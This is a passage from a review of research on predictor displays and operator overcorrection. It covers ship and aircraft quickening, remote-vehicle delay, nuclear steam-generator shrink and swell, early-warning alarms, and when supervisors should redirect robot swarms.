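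A display that shows only p reads zero both when the example ship is 10 degrees short of its new course and turning towards it at 30 degrees per minute, and when the ship is steady on the new course. The rudder belongs in the centre in both cases, so the helmsman can steer well by this number. But an officer can't tell from it whether the ship is already pointing clear of another vessel.

Neal (1996), in *Evaluation of a Display with Both Quickened and Status Information*, describes a similar danger in an aircraft. A pilot turning away from a mountain may see the quickened marker reach the safe position well before the aircraft does, and ease off too soon. A predictor line avoids this confusion because it starts at the aircraft's true position. But quickening needs only one symbol, which matters on a crowded head-up display, and flight directors use the same principle.

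Neal tested whether adding the true position to a quickened display would help. Eighteen licensed pilots used a joystick to follow a target that moved irregularly from side to side. Moving the stick set their marker in motion, and they had to move the stick the opposite way to stop the marker. The screen showed the marker's true position, its quickened position (true position plus an allowance for speed) or both. Each pilot completed five two-minute trials with each display. The table gives their average root-mean-square error, converted to centimetres on the screen.

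| Display | First trial | Third trial | Fifth trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position only | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Quickened position only | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Both | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

In the first trial, the pilots did better with either display that included the quickened marker than with the true position alone. By the third trial, the quickened marker alone had lost its advantage over the true position. In the fifth, they did best with both markers, and the small difference between the other two displays was not statistically significant.

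One reason is that a quickened marker has a built-in error. If it shows the position plus half a second of movement, and the pilot keeps it exactly on a target moving at 10 centimetres per second, the true position is 5 centimetres behind the target. Beginners make larger mistakes than this, so the marker helps them, but a practised pilot can do better than the marker allows. Neal also suggests that the task may have been too easy, or the allowance for speed poorly chosen. Neal describes an earlier experiment by Garg and Schmidt, with three pilots, in which a very large allowance made tracking worse.

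The pilots in Neal's study steered directly, and Neal reports their tracking error but not their stick reversals. Neal also cites a 1981 flight-simulator study by Jensen of curved landing approaches. In that study, more elaborate combinations of prediction and quickening significantly reduced the number of control responses, and intermediate levels gave the best vertical control. Fewer responses suggest less overcorrection, although the count also includes necessary responses.

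### Driving through a 2.6-second delay

For a remote vehicle, the predictor must also compensate for transmission delay. Researchers at Stanford University studied this for a vehicle on the moon, where a command takes about 1.3 seconds to arrive and the picture of its result takes another 1.3 seconds to return.

The Stanford predictor placed a marker on the driver's television picture to show where the vehicle would be 2.6 seconds later. The computer calculated this position from the steering commands of the past 2.6 seconds, whose combined effect the driver could not yet see. At 5 miles per hour, the marker was almost six metres ahead of the vehicle. The calculation required no assumption about the driver's next move, because it used only commands already sent.

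Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, tested a predictor marker with 30 people in a simulator. Participants directly steered a simulated vehicle along a winding road at 2, 3, 4 and 5 miles per hour. The ground was flat, rolling, pitching, or both rolling and pitching. Each person drove every combination of speed and terrain with no delay, with the delay alone, and with both the delay and the marker, making 48 runs of 90 seconds per person. The researchers analysed the last 60 seconds of each run.

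The marker helped at every speed and on every kind of ground, reducing the typical deviation from the road, measured by the standard deviation, by 11 to 42 percent. But it fell far short of cancelling the delay's effect. On flat ground at 5 miles per hour, the delay made the typical deviation about 11 times as large without the marker and almost 7 times as large with it. Leslie and colleagues cite an earlier Stanford field test of this kind of predictor, in which Braisted concluded that people could drive with it nearly as well as with no delay.

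The benefit was smallest on pitching ground, with or without rolling. The marker's position was calculated without allowing for pitch or roll, so it could be misleading when the picture tilted. The measured benefit may also be too low, because the drivers could see the road well ahead and nobody checked whether they followed the marker.

Most drivers thought the marker was of little or no help. The experimenter had urged them to keep the marker on the road and ignore the vehicle's actual position, and Leslie and colleagues suggest that drivers grew frustrated when they couldn't. Like the V-22 pilots who did not notice a slower display, the drivers were poor judges of how the display affected their performance, and a designer who relied on their opinions would have rejected a useful aid.

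The researchers counted how many times each driver crossed the road line, a rough sign of overcorrection, but reported only the size and direction of the deviations. A smaller deviation could mean the drivers swung less widely, less often, or both.

### When to reverse the thrust

Warner's experiment comes closer to measuring overcorrection, because it recorded when people reversed a control. Participants directly controlled a simulated object that moved without friction, like a spacecraft. They could apply a fixed thrust in either direction or none at all, and had to bring the object to rest at a target as quickly as possible. This meant reversing the thrust before the object reached the target. The object stopped short if they reversed the thrust too early, and went past the target if they held the correction too long.

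They did this with exploratory prediction, with on-line prediction and with no prediction. With exploratory prediction, they timed the reversal equally accurately however the object responded. On-line prediction was nearly as good, as long as they did not have to decide very quickly. With no prediction, performance varied more and generally got worse the further ahead they had to think.

The same timing error causes a larger overshoot at higher speed. If a vehicle is coasting towards a target at 2 metres per second and the operator starts braking half a second late, it stops one metre too far. At 4 metres per second, the same error takes it two metres too far. Warner found that effects of this kind explained why some measures of performance still varied when people used exploratory prediction. A designer who looked only at the final miss could therefore blame the display for the effect of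 a faster approach.

Exploratory prediction should suit supervisors, who usually have time to try an order on the model before giving it. This is an inference, since Warner's participants controlled the object themselves. Warner recommended further studies comparing predictive displays with semi-automatic systems and other advanced displays.

### A predictor for air traffic controllers

The experiment closest to supervisory control is in an MIT master's thesis, Rouse (1970), *An Application of Predictor Displays to Air Traffic Control Problems*. Four students and a secretary acted as controllers, giving spoken heading and speed orders to the experimenter, who set two dials on a simulated aircraft. The aircraft carried out each order with a time constant of about a minute while the controller watched.

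Participants had to bring one aircraft to the "gate" where its final approach began, at 180 miles per hour and on the right heading. The display showed the aircraft's position, either alone or with a line predicting its next 20 or 40 seconds of flight. The line showed where the aircraft would go if the last order stayed in force, including any part of a turn it had yet to make. Each participant completed 96 runs. The score combined the time taken with the aircraft's position and direction at the gate.

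Participants scored significantly better with the 20-second line than with no prediction, but they were no faster. Rouse traced the improvement in score to a component that rewarded an aircraft for heading back towards the centre as it crossed the gate. The 40-second line was not significantly better than no prediction, and the aircraft took longer to reach the gate with it than with the 20-second line.

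Rouse's explanation describes a clear case of overcorrection, in which participants spent time correcting errors that the longer line showed but that would never have happened. If a controller intends to turn an aircraft in 25 seconds, a 40-second line extends 15 seconds past the turning point, or about three quarters of a mile at 180 miles per hour, along a course the aircraft will not fly. A controller who reacts to the end of the line may order a turn too soon and then have to order another to undo it.

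The evidence for this is indirect, because Rouse inferred the extra corrections from the longer times and did not report how many orders participants gave. The times could also have been longer because participants slowed the aircraft while they studied a longer line. A record of heading orders and reversals would have distinguished between the two explanations.

In a second experiment, three of the students each guided three aircraft to the gate in a set order while keeping them at least three miles apart. The 20-second line produced a significant difference in only one of the four starting arrangements. Rouse suggested that very difficult tasks overload controllers, who then ignore the display and rely on intuition. That would be a serious limit for supervisors, who may most want a prediction when they are busiest. But three people are too few to establish Rouse's explanation, and the display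 may have made little difference to them.

In most cases, participants learned faster with the predictor, and its advantage shrank with practice. Because the same people used every display, skill gained with one could carry over to another, so the predictor's effect on learning may have been larger than it appeared.

### When the line is wrong

These simulator experiments tested predictors under unusually favorable conditions. Rouse's predictor used the same equations and settings as the simulated aircraft, and there was no wind. The most elaborate predictor in van Breda and Passenier's experiment showed the ship's exact future path. At sea, a predictor's model of the ship will be wrong to some extent.

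Suppose the model assumes that 10 degrees of rudder will turn the ship at 30 degrees per minute, but in shallow water the ship reaches only 24. In a steady turn, the model predicts that the heading will change by about 28 degrees in the next minute, but it will change by only 24. An officer who trusts the predicted path will take the rudder off too soon. If the ship turned faster than the model assumed, the predicted path would show too little turn, and the officer might add rudder and overshoot.

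The simple curve predicts the path correctly in this case because it uses the measured rate of turn, which already includes the effect of the shallow water. A full model is better at the start of a turn, when the rate is still increasing, but only if it describes the ship correctly.

A model of the autopilot can also be wrong. If the designers of a supervisory predictor on the Crown Princess had assumed deep water, as the autopilot's makers did, the display would probably have shown the swings dying away while they were actually growing. This would have given the officers a reason to leave the autopilot engaged at full speed.

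One remedy is to adjust the model while the ship is under way. Passenier's doctoral thesis, *An adaptive track predictor for ships* (1989), covers such predictors. Adjustment takes time, however, and measurements taken on a steady course give little information about how the ship will turn. The model may therefore be least reliable at the start of the first turn after the ship enters shallow water.

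Wind and current also move a ship off the predicted line. A prediction based only on heading and speed through the water leaves out the current. One based on the ship's measured movement over the ground includes the present drift, but if the display rotates that whole movement with the ship's turn, it wrongly rotates the current too. For the example ship in a steady turn at 10 knots, with a two-knot current, this adds an error of about 16 metres in a minute.

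Simple extrapolators also need stable, accurate sensors, and Van Breda's doctoral thesis, *Anticipating behaviour in supervisory vehicle control* (1999), questions whether sensors in practice are good enough. In the earlier example of noisy heading readings, the calculated rate of turn had a typical error of about 8.5 degrees per minute. At 10 knots, this moves the end of a one-minute curve by about 23 metres to either side, and the end of a two-minute curve by about 90 metres. An officer could mistake one of these jumps for a change in the ship's movement.

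Besides filtering the rate, the designer can shorten the line. In the noise example, halving the line's length cuts the sideways movement at its end to a quarter.

### How far ahead to look

The right length also depends on when the next order is due. Van Breda's thesis gives 5 to 10 times the time constant of the controlled system as an example of a limited time horizon, or 100 to 200 seconds for its example ship. Rouse's participants did worse with a 40-second line than with a 20-second line when the aircraft's time constant was about a minute. The system's lag alone therefore doesn't determine the right length. A line that assumes no new orders is most useful up to the point where the supervisor expects to give one. Beyond that point, the computer could base the line on the planned orders, as long as the display makes clear that the supervisor has not yet given them.

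A thin line looks equally certain along its whole length. The designer could instead draw a band that widens with distance, based on how far the system has strayed from past predictions. If the intended track lies well inside the band, the prediction alone gives the supervisor little reason to correct yet. But a band could also encourage supervisors to wait too long, especially if it is wider than the real uncertainty. The experiments with a predicted line or marker described here did not test such a band.

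Van Breda's five simulator experiments, with aircraft and ship tasks, addressed supervisory control more directly than most research on predictors. Navigators first set the controls roughly, using the planned route and rules of thumb, then corrected the settings according to the error shown by the path predictor. Any fault in the predicted path therefore mainly affects these corrections. Van Breda measured guidance accuracy and navigation quality, and concluded that navigators also need to see the planned route and the limits of safe manoeuvring.

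*Capability Prediction* (2000) describes a display that adds the ship's predicted room to manoeuvre, including the boundaries of safe operation, to ordinary radar information about other ships. In the experiment reported in *Predictive displays to improve situation awareness*, navigators using this kind of display went inside the minimum permitted distance from other ships a quarter as often as those using ordinary radar plotting.

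That measures safety and does not show whether the navigators gave fewer or smaller orders. An officer shown a single recommended course may keep correcting small departures from it. Showing a range of safe courses could discourage this kind of overcorrection, because the officer can see that a ship two degrees off its planned course still has plenty of room.

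## Showing the predicted state of an industrial process

People who control a slow process by hand gradually learn to predict it. In 1962 Crossman and Cooke studied this with a water bath, which heats up slowly. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978) reviews their work and similar laboratory studies. Beginners who have to bring a simple process to a new value make one large adjustment, then overcorrect, "hunting" back and forth around the target, and finally hold the process there. The hunting disappears with practice. An experienced controller of the water bath could make accurate adjustments without seeing their results.

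These people controlled the process directly. Research by Brigham and Laios, which Goillau cites, found that operators cannot keep up the skill by only watching an automatic controller. People also have trouble noticing gradual changes in speed, and their forecasts get worse when they have to look more than one step ahead. A predictor display could do some of this work for them by running a fast model of the process from its present state.

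### Slow responses, many variables and automatic controllers

Bainbridge (1974) points out in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* that most studies of human control are about pilots and drivers. Their performance depends largely on how quickly they can move, but speed of movement hardly matters in a plant that takes minutes or hours to respond. A bigger risk there is forgetting a pending correction.

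The variables in a plant also affect one another. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, warns that controlling one part of a closely connected system may interfere with another. In a distillation column, for example, a pump returns cooled liquid to the top. If the pump weakens, the top of the column gets hotter and liquid builds up in the tank that feeds the pump. Temperatures lower down then rise, the liquid level at the bottom falls, and finally the pressure rises. In one simulated column, this fault set off eight alarms, so an operator who treated each alarm as a separate error could make eight corrections when one was enough.

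Automatic controllers correct errors at the same time as the operator. Suppose a disturbance leaves a reactor 6 degrees too hot, and its temperature controller removes errors with a time constant of ten minutes. If the operator does nothing, the reactor will be 2.2 degrees too hot after ten minutes and 0.8 degrees too hot after twenty. If the operator responds to the first reading by lowering the controller's target by 6 degrees, the reactor will be 4.4 degrees too cold after twenty minutes and still cooling. The operator will then have to raise the target again. A prediction that included the controller's action would have shown the error disappearing without the operator's intervention.

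### A level that first moves the wrong way

In a pressurised-water nuclear plant, hot water from the reactor passes through tubes in a steam generator and boils the water around them. The operator has to keep the water level around the tubes within limits. This boiling water is full of steam bubbles, which take up room and raise the level. Adding cold water can therefore lead to overcorrection as follows:

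1. The level is low, so the operator opens the feedwater valve.
2. The cold water makes some of the bubbles collapse. The level falls, even though the steam generator now contains more water.
3. The operator sees the level falling and opens the valve further, which makes it fall again.
4. The added water builds up, and the level starts to rise faster than the operator intended.
5. The operator closes the valve. With less cold water coming in, more bubbles form, and the level rises further still.

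Engineers call the two effects shrink and swell. In a made-up example, each extra turn of the valve adds enough water to raise the level by 2 centimetres per minute. The extra turn also makes the boiling water shrink, which lowers the level by up to 6 centimetres with a time constant of 30 seconds. After t minutes, one extra turn has changed the level by 2t − 6(1 − e^(−2t)) centimetres. The level stays below its starting point for about the first three minutes.

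In the next table, the level starts 4 centimetres low, and the operator adds a turn each minute until the level stops falling. The last column shows where the level would settle if the operator removed all the extra turns at that moment.

| Minute | Extra turns on the valve | Level on the gauge, cm from target | Level it would settle at, cm from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4.0 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | −7.2 | −2 |
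| 2 | 3 | −9.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −9.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | −3.9 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 6 | 0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 7 | 0 | 19.7 | 20 |

By minute 2 there is already too much water, but the gauge shows the level at its lowest so far. When the operator closes the valve at minute 5, the gauge reads only 2 centimetres above target, and the level then rises almost 18 centimetres more.

One extra turn, held for two minutes and then reversed, would have brought the level up to the target without overshoot. The operator would have had to reverse it when the gauge was at −5.9, lower than at the start.

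Smaller corrections also help. Suppose the operator keeps adjusting the valve by k turns for each centimetre of error on the gauge. The error x then follows 0.5x″ + (1 − 5k)x′ + 2kx = 0. The middle term damps the swings until k reaches 0.2, and above that value the swings grow. There is no overshoot if k is at most about 0.08. The operator's first correction in the table was a quarter of a turn per centimetre, which is above both limits. In a tank without shrink and swell, a delay of almost four minutes would give the same upper limit, although this gauge starts to move at once.

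Steam generators are especially hard to control by hand at low power. According to Shen (2006), in *Advanced Feedwater Control for Next Generation Nuclear Power Systems*, the feedwater is then so much colder than the boiling water that small changes in its flow can make the level oscillate, which can lead to a reactor trip, an automatic shutdown. The usual automatic controller uses the level, the steam flow and the feedwater flow. At low power the feedwater flow signal is so unreliable that operators have to take over, and *A new approach to controlling the water level of U-tube steam generators* reports a large number of trips under these conditions. That fits the sequence above, but it doesn't show how many of the trips began with an operator who trusted the falling level.

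### What to show the operator

The last column of the table would make a useful display. It is "stabilised", meaning it shows the state the system will settle into, and it moves in the right direction from the start. An operator who closed the valve when this value reached zero would add the right amount of water.

Calculating the settled level requires measurements of how much water is going in and how much steam is coming out. At low power, the feedwater measurement is the unreliable one. In the example, a flow error equivalent to half a turn of the valve would make the calculated level drift by 1 centimetre per minute. The computer could correct the drift whenever the valve and the gauge had both been steady for a few minutes, because water would then be going in as fast as steam was coming out, and the gauge would be close to the settled level.

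Another option is to estimate the amount of water from other measurements. Shen trained a neural network to do this from temperatures, steam pressure and feedwater flow, for a reactor design in which instruments cannot measure the level or mass of water directly. The estimate was for an automatic controller, but a display could show it too. *A new approach* describes a controller that uses steam pressure but no flow signals, and temporarily moves the target level to allow for shrink and swell. This could save the operator from having to take over. A supervisor would still need to see why the target was moving, or might try to move it back.

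The operator needs to see the predicted path of the gauge level, with the trip limits marked, as well as the level at which it will settle, because the plant's protection system responds to the measured level. Two extra turns for one minute add as much water as one turn for two minutes, but they take the gauge down to 10.4 centimetres below target instead of 7.2. If the reactor tripped at 10 centimetres below target, the faster correction would shut it down despite adding the right amount of water.

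In *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Clark, Banks and colleagues proposed a predictor for the water level in a boiling water reactor, for operators to use when they control the level manually. They gave several reasons why the nuclear industry had not adopted such displays. The model has to match the reactor's type, manufacturer and age, and engineers did not fully understand how all the important variables affected one another. The paper does not test the display on operators in a plant.

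### When a trend chart is enough

A trend chart shows how a value has changed up to now. It needs no model of the plant and can't show a wrong prediction, but the operator has to predict how the value will change next.

Clark and colleagues write that showing the past course of a variable improves control dramatically. But in a 1964 study by Poulton, described by Goillau, people followed a moving track by hand, and seeing its past course helped only when the track was complex and they could not see ahead. Seeing the course ahead reduced their errors in every condition, especially when they could see as far as the next change of direction. However, they saw the real track ahead, whereas a plant predictor can show only a calculated course.

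In an experiment closer to an operator's job, people had to detect and deal with faults in a simulated power plant, some local and some affecting the whole plant. They responded significantly faster when displays showed how values changed over time, whether or not the displays included a prediction. This supports using trend charts to get people to act sooner, but response time does not show whether their corrections were the right size.

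A trend chart is probably enough when the operator mainly has to notice a drift and no large correction is pending. It also works when a process keeps moving in the same direction for a while, such as a slowly filling tank. It can be the better choice when nobody has a reliable model, for example after a fault has changed how the plant responds.

In the steam generator example, a chart of the level alone would make things worse. At minute 2 it shows a fall from −4 to −7.2 to −9.1, and anyone who extends the line will expect a further fall and add water. A predictor that only extrapolates the present trend would also wrongly predict a further fall. If the chart also showed the valve position, the operator could see that each fall followed an opening of the valve. That might be enough to make them wait, but they would still need a prediction to work out how much water to add.

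### Predictions in an unpredictable plant

The best-documented case of a predictor moving from the laboratory to a working plant comes from steelmaking. Goillau describes studies of soaking pits, the furnaces that heat steel ingots evenly before rolling. A scheduler decides which steel goes into which pit, so that the rolling mill always has hot ingots. The scheduler's job is planning rather than steering, and is closer to supervisory control than the tasks in most predictor experiments on ships and aircraft.

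In the early 1970s Ketteringham and O'Brien gave schedulers a computer model that let them try out a decision before making it. The number of ingots rolled per shift rose by 10.5 percent in simulation, but the improvement in the plant was very small. Schedulers often had to abandon the plans they had made with the model, because steel did not arrive and pits did not become free when expected. Equipment broke down, and neighbouring parts of the plant coordinated badly. The simulation had included breakdowns but not the poor coordination, because members of the research team had played the operators in the neighbouring areas.

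Laios tested ways to show this uncertainty in a laboratory version of the task. When arrival times were uncertain, a predictor based on single estimated times produced no statistically significant improvement. In a later experiment, eight people performed significantly better when the display showed the interval in which each ingot would arrive instead of a single time. Using better statistics to make the intervals about 20 percent narrower brought no further benefit. This is some evidence for showing a prediction as a range, at least when people are planning.

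Goillau then had 36 students do a similar task with predictions that reached 10, 20 or 35 minutes ahead. Longer predictions reduced scheduling errors only when arrival times were certain. When uncertainty was high, the students planned fewer steps ahead, and one said, "I just had to wait and see".

Neither Laios nor Goillau counted how often people changed a plan and then changed it back, which would have been the closest thing to overcorrection in this task. Goillau also studied predictors in continuous chemical processes, first in a laboratory simulation and later on a partly simulated reactor with experienced operators. On the reactor, Goillau measured the percentage of material converted, the calculated profit and the standard deviation of the controlled variable. None of these measures distinguishes oscillating around the target from correcting too slowly.

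### Early-warning alarms

An ordinary alarm sounds when a value crosses a limit, while an early-warning alarm alerts the operator before a predicted crossing, which gives more time to decide on a correction.

Operators can be very short of time. Before the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in less than eleven minutes. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues cite this case in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, which tests whether early warnings help people find the cause of a fault.

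Their 61 participants, all chemical engineering students, watched a simulation of the distillation column described earlier. They could see 23 measured values, eight with alarms, and open a chart of the last 20 seconds for each value. Each student diagnosed faults by choosing from a list of causes, both with and without early warnings. A diagnosis scored 1 for the right cause, 0.5 for a wrong cause in the right part of the plant, and 0 otherwise.

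| | With early warnings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Average accuracy score | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The 20-second gain was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The warnings came an average of 28 seconds before the alarms, so participants used most of the extra time to answer earlier rather than to check their diagnosis. Adhitya and colleagues point out that the warnings gave the same information as the alarms, only sooner.

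The effect of early warnings on accuracy may depend on the person. The 21 best participants scored 0.94 with or without warnings, but the 20 weakest scored 0.46 without them and 0.29 with them. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from the same scores, so this is only weak evidence that early warnings can hurry less capable people into a wrong answer. More than three quarters of all participants found the warnings helpful.

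The participants only made diagnoses and did not adjust the plant, so the study did not measure overcorrection. In a real plant, a faster diagnosis would allow an earlier and probably smaller correction if it was right, but a wrong diagnosis would give the operator more time to make things worse before the first result appeared.

Early warnings can also cause overcorrection directly if they do not account for what the operator has just done. In the steam generator example, half a minute after the operator opens the valve by one turn, the gauge is at −6.8 and falling at 2.4 centimetres per minute. If a low-level alarm is set at −8, a warning based on the current trend will predict that the alarm will sound in 30 seconds. If the operator does nothing more, the level will stop falling at −7.2 and the alarm will not sound. If the operator responds to the warning by opening the valve another turn,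 the level will fall past −10 and set off the alarm. To avoid this, the warning has to come from a model that includes pending corrections and the way the level shrinks.

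## Showing when a group of robots has settled

A supervisor can correct a group of robots a second time too soon, even when they see everything correctly, because the robots need time to agree on how to carry out the first command. In a steam generator, by contrast, an operator can do this because the gauge is misleading.

### How robots agree on a heading

In the experiment by Walker and colleagues described earlier, 40 simulated robots each misread a new heading, then averaged their headings with those of their neighbours every two seconds.

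A made-up example with a smaller group shows how long settling can take. Five robots travel side by side, and each senses only the robots next to it. After a new command, their headings are off by 60, 30, 0, −30 and −60 degrees.

| Seconds after the command | Error of the two outer robots | Error of their neighbours | Angle between the outer robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±60° | ±30° | 120° |
| 2 | ±45° | ±30° | 90° |
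| 6 | ±31° | ±21° | 63° |
| 10 | ±22° | ±14° | 43° |
| 20 | ±9° | ±6° | 17° |
| 28 | ±4° | ±3° | 8° |

It takes 28 seconds for all five robots to come within 5 degrees of the ordered heading. If every robot could sense all the others, they would agree after one round, which takes two seconds.

If the supervisor sends a new heading every six seconds, and each one brings back errors of the same size, the outer robots never come closer than about 31 degrees to the ordered heading. At the experiment's speed of half a metre per second, they also move more than four metres further apart sideways in those six seconds. The robots could sense neighbours only within four metres, so frequent commands can stretch a group until it splits. Robots with fewer neighbours in range also tend to take longer to agree.

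The errors in this example cancel out, but usually they don't, and the robots settle on a heading that is somewhat wrong. The supervisor may then need to correct the heading, but can judge by how much only after the robots have agreed.

### Neglect tolerance and neglect benevolence

Earlier research on robots that work independently assumed that a robot performs worse the longer it is neglected. Its neglect tolerance is how long a supervisor can leave it alone before its performance suffers. The lecture slides *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) explain how this limits the number of robots one person can handle. For example, if each robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the supervisor can attend to five others in the meantime, so the limit is six robots.

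In neglect benevolence, waiting before sending another command helps a group of robots. While the group is still agreeing, the display should therefore show that the last command needs more time. For independent robots, it should instead show which robot has waited too long.

The same group can have both properties. Once the robots agree on a heading, they keep moving along it, and at half a metre per second they would cross the experiment's 100-metre search area in 200 seconds. The supervisor therefore needs to know the earliest and latest sensible times for the next command.

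### The best moment to redirect a group

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defined the property formally and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time for a command. As Sycara presents it, the definition applies to a system with its automatic controllers, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a new goal, and one command. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command immediately in that state makes performance worse than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

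Sycara reports a proof that every stable linear time-invariant system has at least one state in which waiting helps. Such systems settle, respond in proportion to their inputs and follow rules that do not change over time. The proof does not mean that waiting always helps.

Suppose a group is 100 metres from its goal and approaches it with a time constant of ten seconds. The supervisor then learns of a new goal, 20 metres short of the old one. Once the supervisor redirects the group, it will approach the new goal with the same time constant.

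| When the supervisor redirects the group | When it comes within 1 metre of the new goal and stays there |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 44 seconds |
| After 10 seconds | 38 seconds |
| After 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| After 20 seconds | 39 seconds |
| After 46 seconds | 75 seconds |

The group moves faster while heading for the old goal, which is farther away, and passes the new goal after about 16 seconds. Redirecting the group at that moment instead of immediately saves 28 seconds. But if the new goal were 20 metres beyond the old one, the group would take 48 seconds when redirected immediately and 50 seconds when redirected ten seconds later.

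At 46 seconds the group is within a metre of the old goal, so a display would show it as settled, but this is the worst time in the table to redirect it. A supervisor who is changing a group's goal may need to see when the group will pass closest to the new one, and a display of when the robots agree does not show that.

In a simulated formation change on Sycara's slides, a command at 10.0 seconds was too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. In another example, the group split when the supervisor redirected it immediately, and only four robots reached the new goal, but all of them reached it when the command came later.

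Participants in the 2015 experiment by Nagavalli and colleagues learned to give commands close to the best moment. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, add that people's commands almost always came before it. Sycara suggests that the timing is hard to judge because people recognise a group by its members' shared heading and speed, and robots changing formation provide few of these cues.

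### Forty robots and a ten-second delay

In Walker and colleagues' study, 21 participants each trained for ten minutes and then searched three areas, each with 40 hidden targets. A worksheet showed roughly how many targets were in each region. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at the same time from within four metres, so participants had to keep the robots together.

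Participants did three searches in random order: one without delay, one with a ten-second delay in each direction, and one with the same delay and a predictor. The predictor drew a pale shadow 20 seconds ahead of each robot's displayed position, along its current heading. The displayed position was ten seconds old, so the shadow showed where the robot would be in ten seconds, when a new command would reach it. If an earlier command was still on its way, the shadow stopped where the robot would receive it.

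| Average per search | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of target-rich regions, m² per second | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity is a number calculated from which robots are in range of one another. It is zero if the group has split, and higher values mean that a split is less likely.

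The delay significantly reduced both the number of targets found and the coverage. On average, the predictor recovered about two thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage. With the predictor, neither measure differed significantly from the search without delay, but a study with 21 people can easily miss a real difference. Walker and colleagues' conclusion that the predictor removed the harm is therefore too strong. They also reported no direct test of whether people did better with the predictor than with the delay alone.

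The delay cut commands by about a third and kept the group better connected, but people found fewer targets. These results don't fit the view that people command robots too often and that anything that slows them down helps.

A likely reason is that the delay made people wait without helping them choose the right moment. The robots travelled five metres before a command reached them, and another five before the supervisor could see them turn. Even a well-connected group finds no targets if it has already passed them. With the predictor, people gave nearly as few commands as with the delay alone but found more targets on average, which suggests the predictor helped them choose better moments or headings.

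Some of the extra commands that people gave without delay were probably useful. The study did not count reversals or separate necessary commands from overcorrections, so it cannot show how many were useful.

The supervisor could also order the robots to draw together if they were more than three metres apart and to separate if they were closer than 1.5. Giving this order too soon disturbed the robots' estimates of their neighbours' headings, because they based those estimates on their neighbours' movements. Even so, with the delay, only 27 percent of these orders came more than 20 seconds after the heading command, so people gave most of them before they could see the command's effect. With the predictor, the figure was 30 percent.

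When people gave this order after most heading commands, the robots' headings ended up further from the one ordered. When they gave it least, the group covered less ground. The number of targets found did not differ. A display that always prompted people to wait for the robots to agree would have helped those who wanted accurate headings, but could have hindered those who cared more about keeping the group together.

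### When people step in to help a robot

Waiting can also help with a single robot, if it can get out of trouble by itself. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels on its own. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Each person watched four recorded scenarios and could intervene by giving the robot a new point to drive to.

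Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, who waited until closer to the point where the robot failed. One of the experienced participants thought the robot might have corrected itself "if I had been more patient". The study cannot show whether novices intervene more often, because each scenario ended at the first intervention.

The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each intervention. The robot explored more of the tunnels after help from the intermediate and experienced groups than after help from novices or with no help. Novices' interventions made no significant difference. In one scenario, the robot's only serious mistake came near the end, and on average it covered more ground by itself than with human help.

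Novices also often pointed the robot in a poor direction, so their timing may not be the reason their help brought a smaller benefit. The statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four scenarios as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Novices also rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants at 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. These ratings came from 19 of the 27 people. If the pattern holds more widely, designers can't rely on novices to hesitate when they are unsure.

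Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help. That would also make it easier for a supervisor to wait, because they could take the absence of a request as a sign that the robot didn't need help. But a robot can ask only if it detects the problem. In the scenario where the robot did best alone, it mistakenly chose a tunnel it had already explored, and it might not have recognised that as a reason to ask.

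### How often to suggest a new plan

A computer can also prompt people to intervene too often. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles. A planning program prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. More frequent prompts raised the operators' workload and lowered the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative also increased their workload and made the vehicles less effective.

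The vehicles could keep working without these prompts, since they followed the last approved plan and could swap tasks among themselves. "Replanning" here meant comparing the suggested plan with the current one, and the operator could reject the suggestion. The results therefore show the harm from interrupting operators, but not how many unnecessary changes the operators made.

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) then gave 29 operators a dial that could set the interval anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute missions, one starting at each of the original intervals. The operators used the dial in 62 percent of the missions, but the starting interval still influenced them. The median interval over a mission was 30 seconds for missions that started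 at 30 seconds, 45 for those that started at 45, and 93 for those that started at 120. Shorter starting intervals again led to significantly lower system performance.

*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, states that operators favoured particular intervals whatever interval they started with. But the figures in the later paper support an influence of the starting value, so a designer should choose the default carefully even if operators can change it. The abstract also reports that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking, so the best interval depends on which matters more.

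### Ways to show settling

| Display | What the supervisor sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marker of agreement | How closely the robots agree now | In the 2015 experiment by Nagavalli and colleagues, showing the quantities on which robots converge could improve timing |
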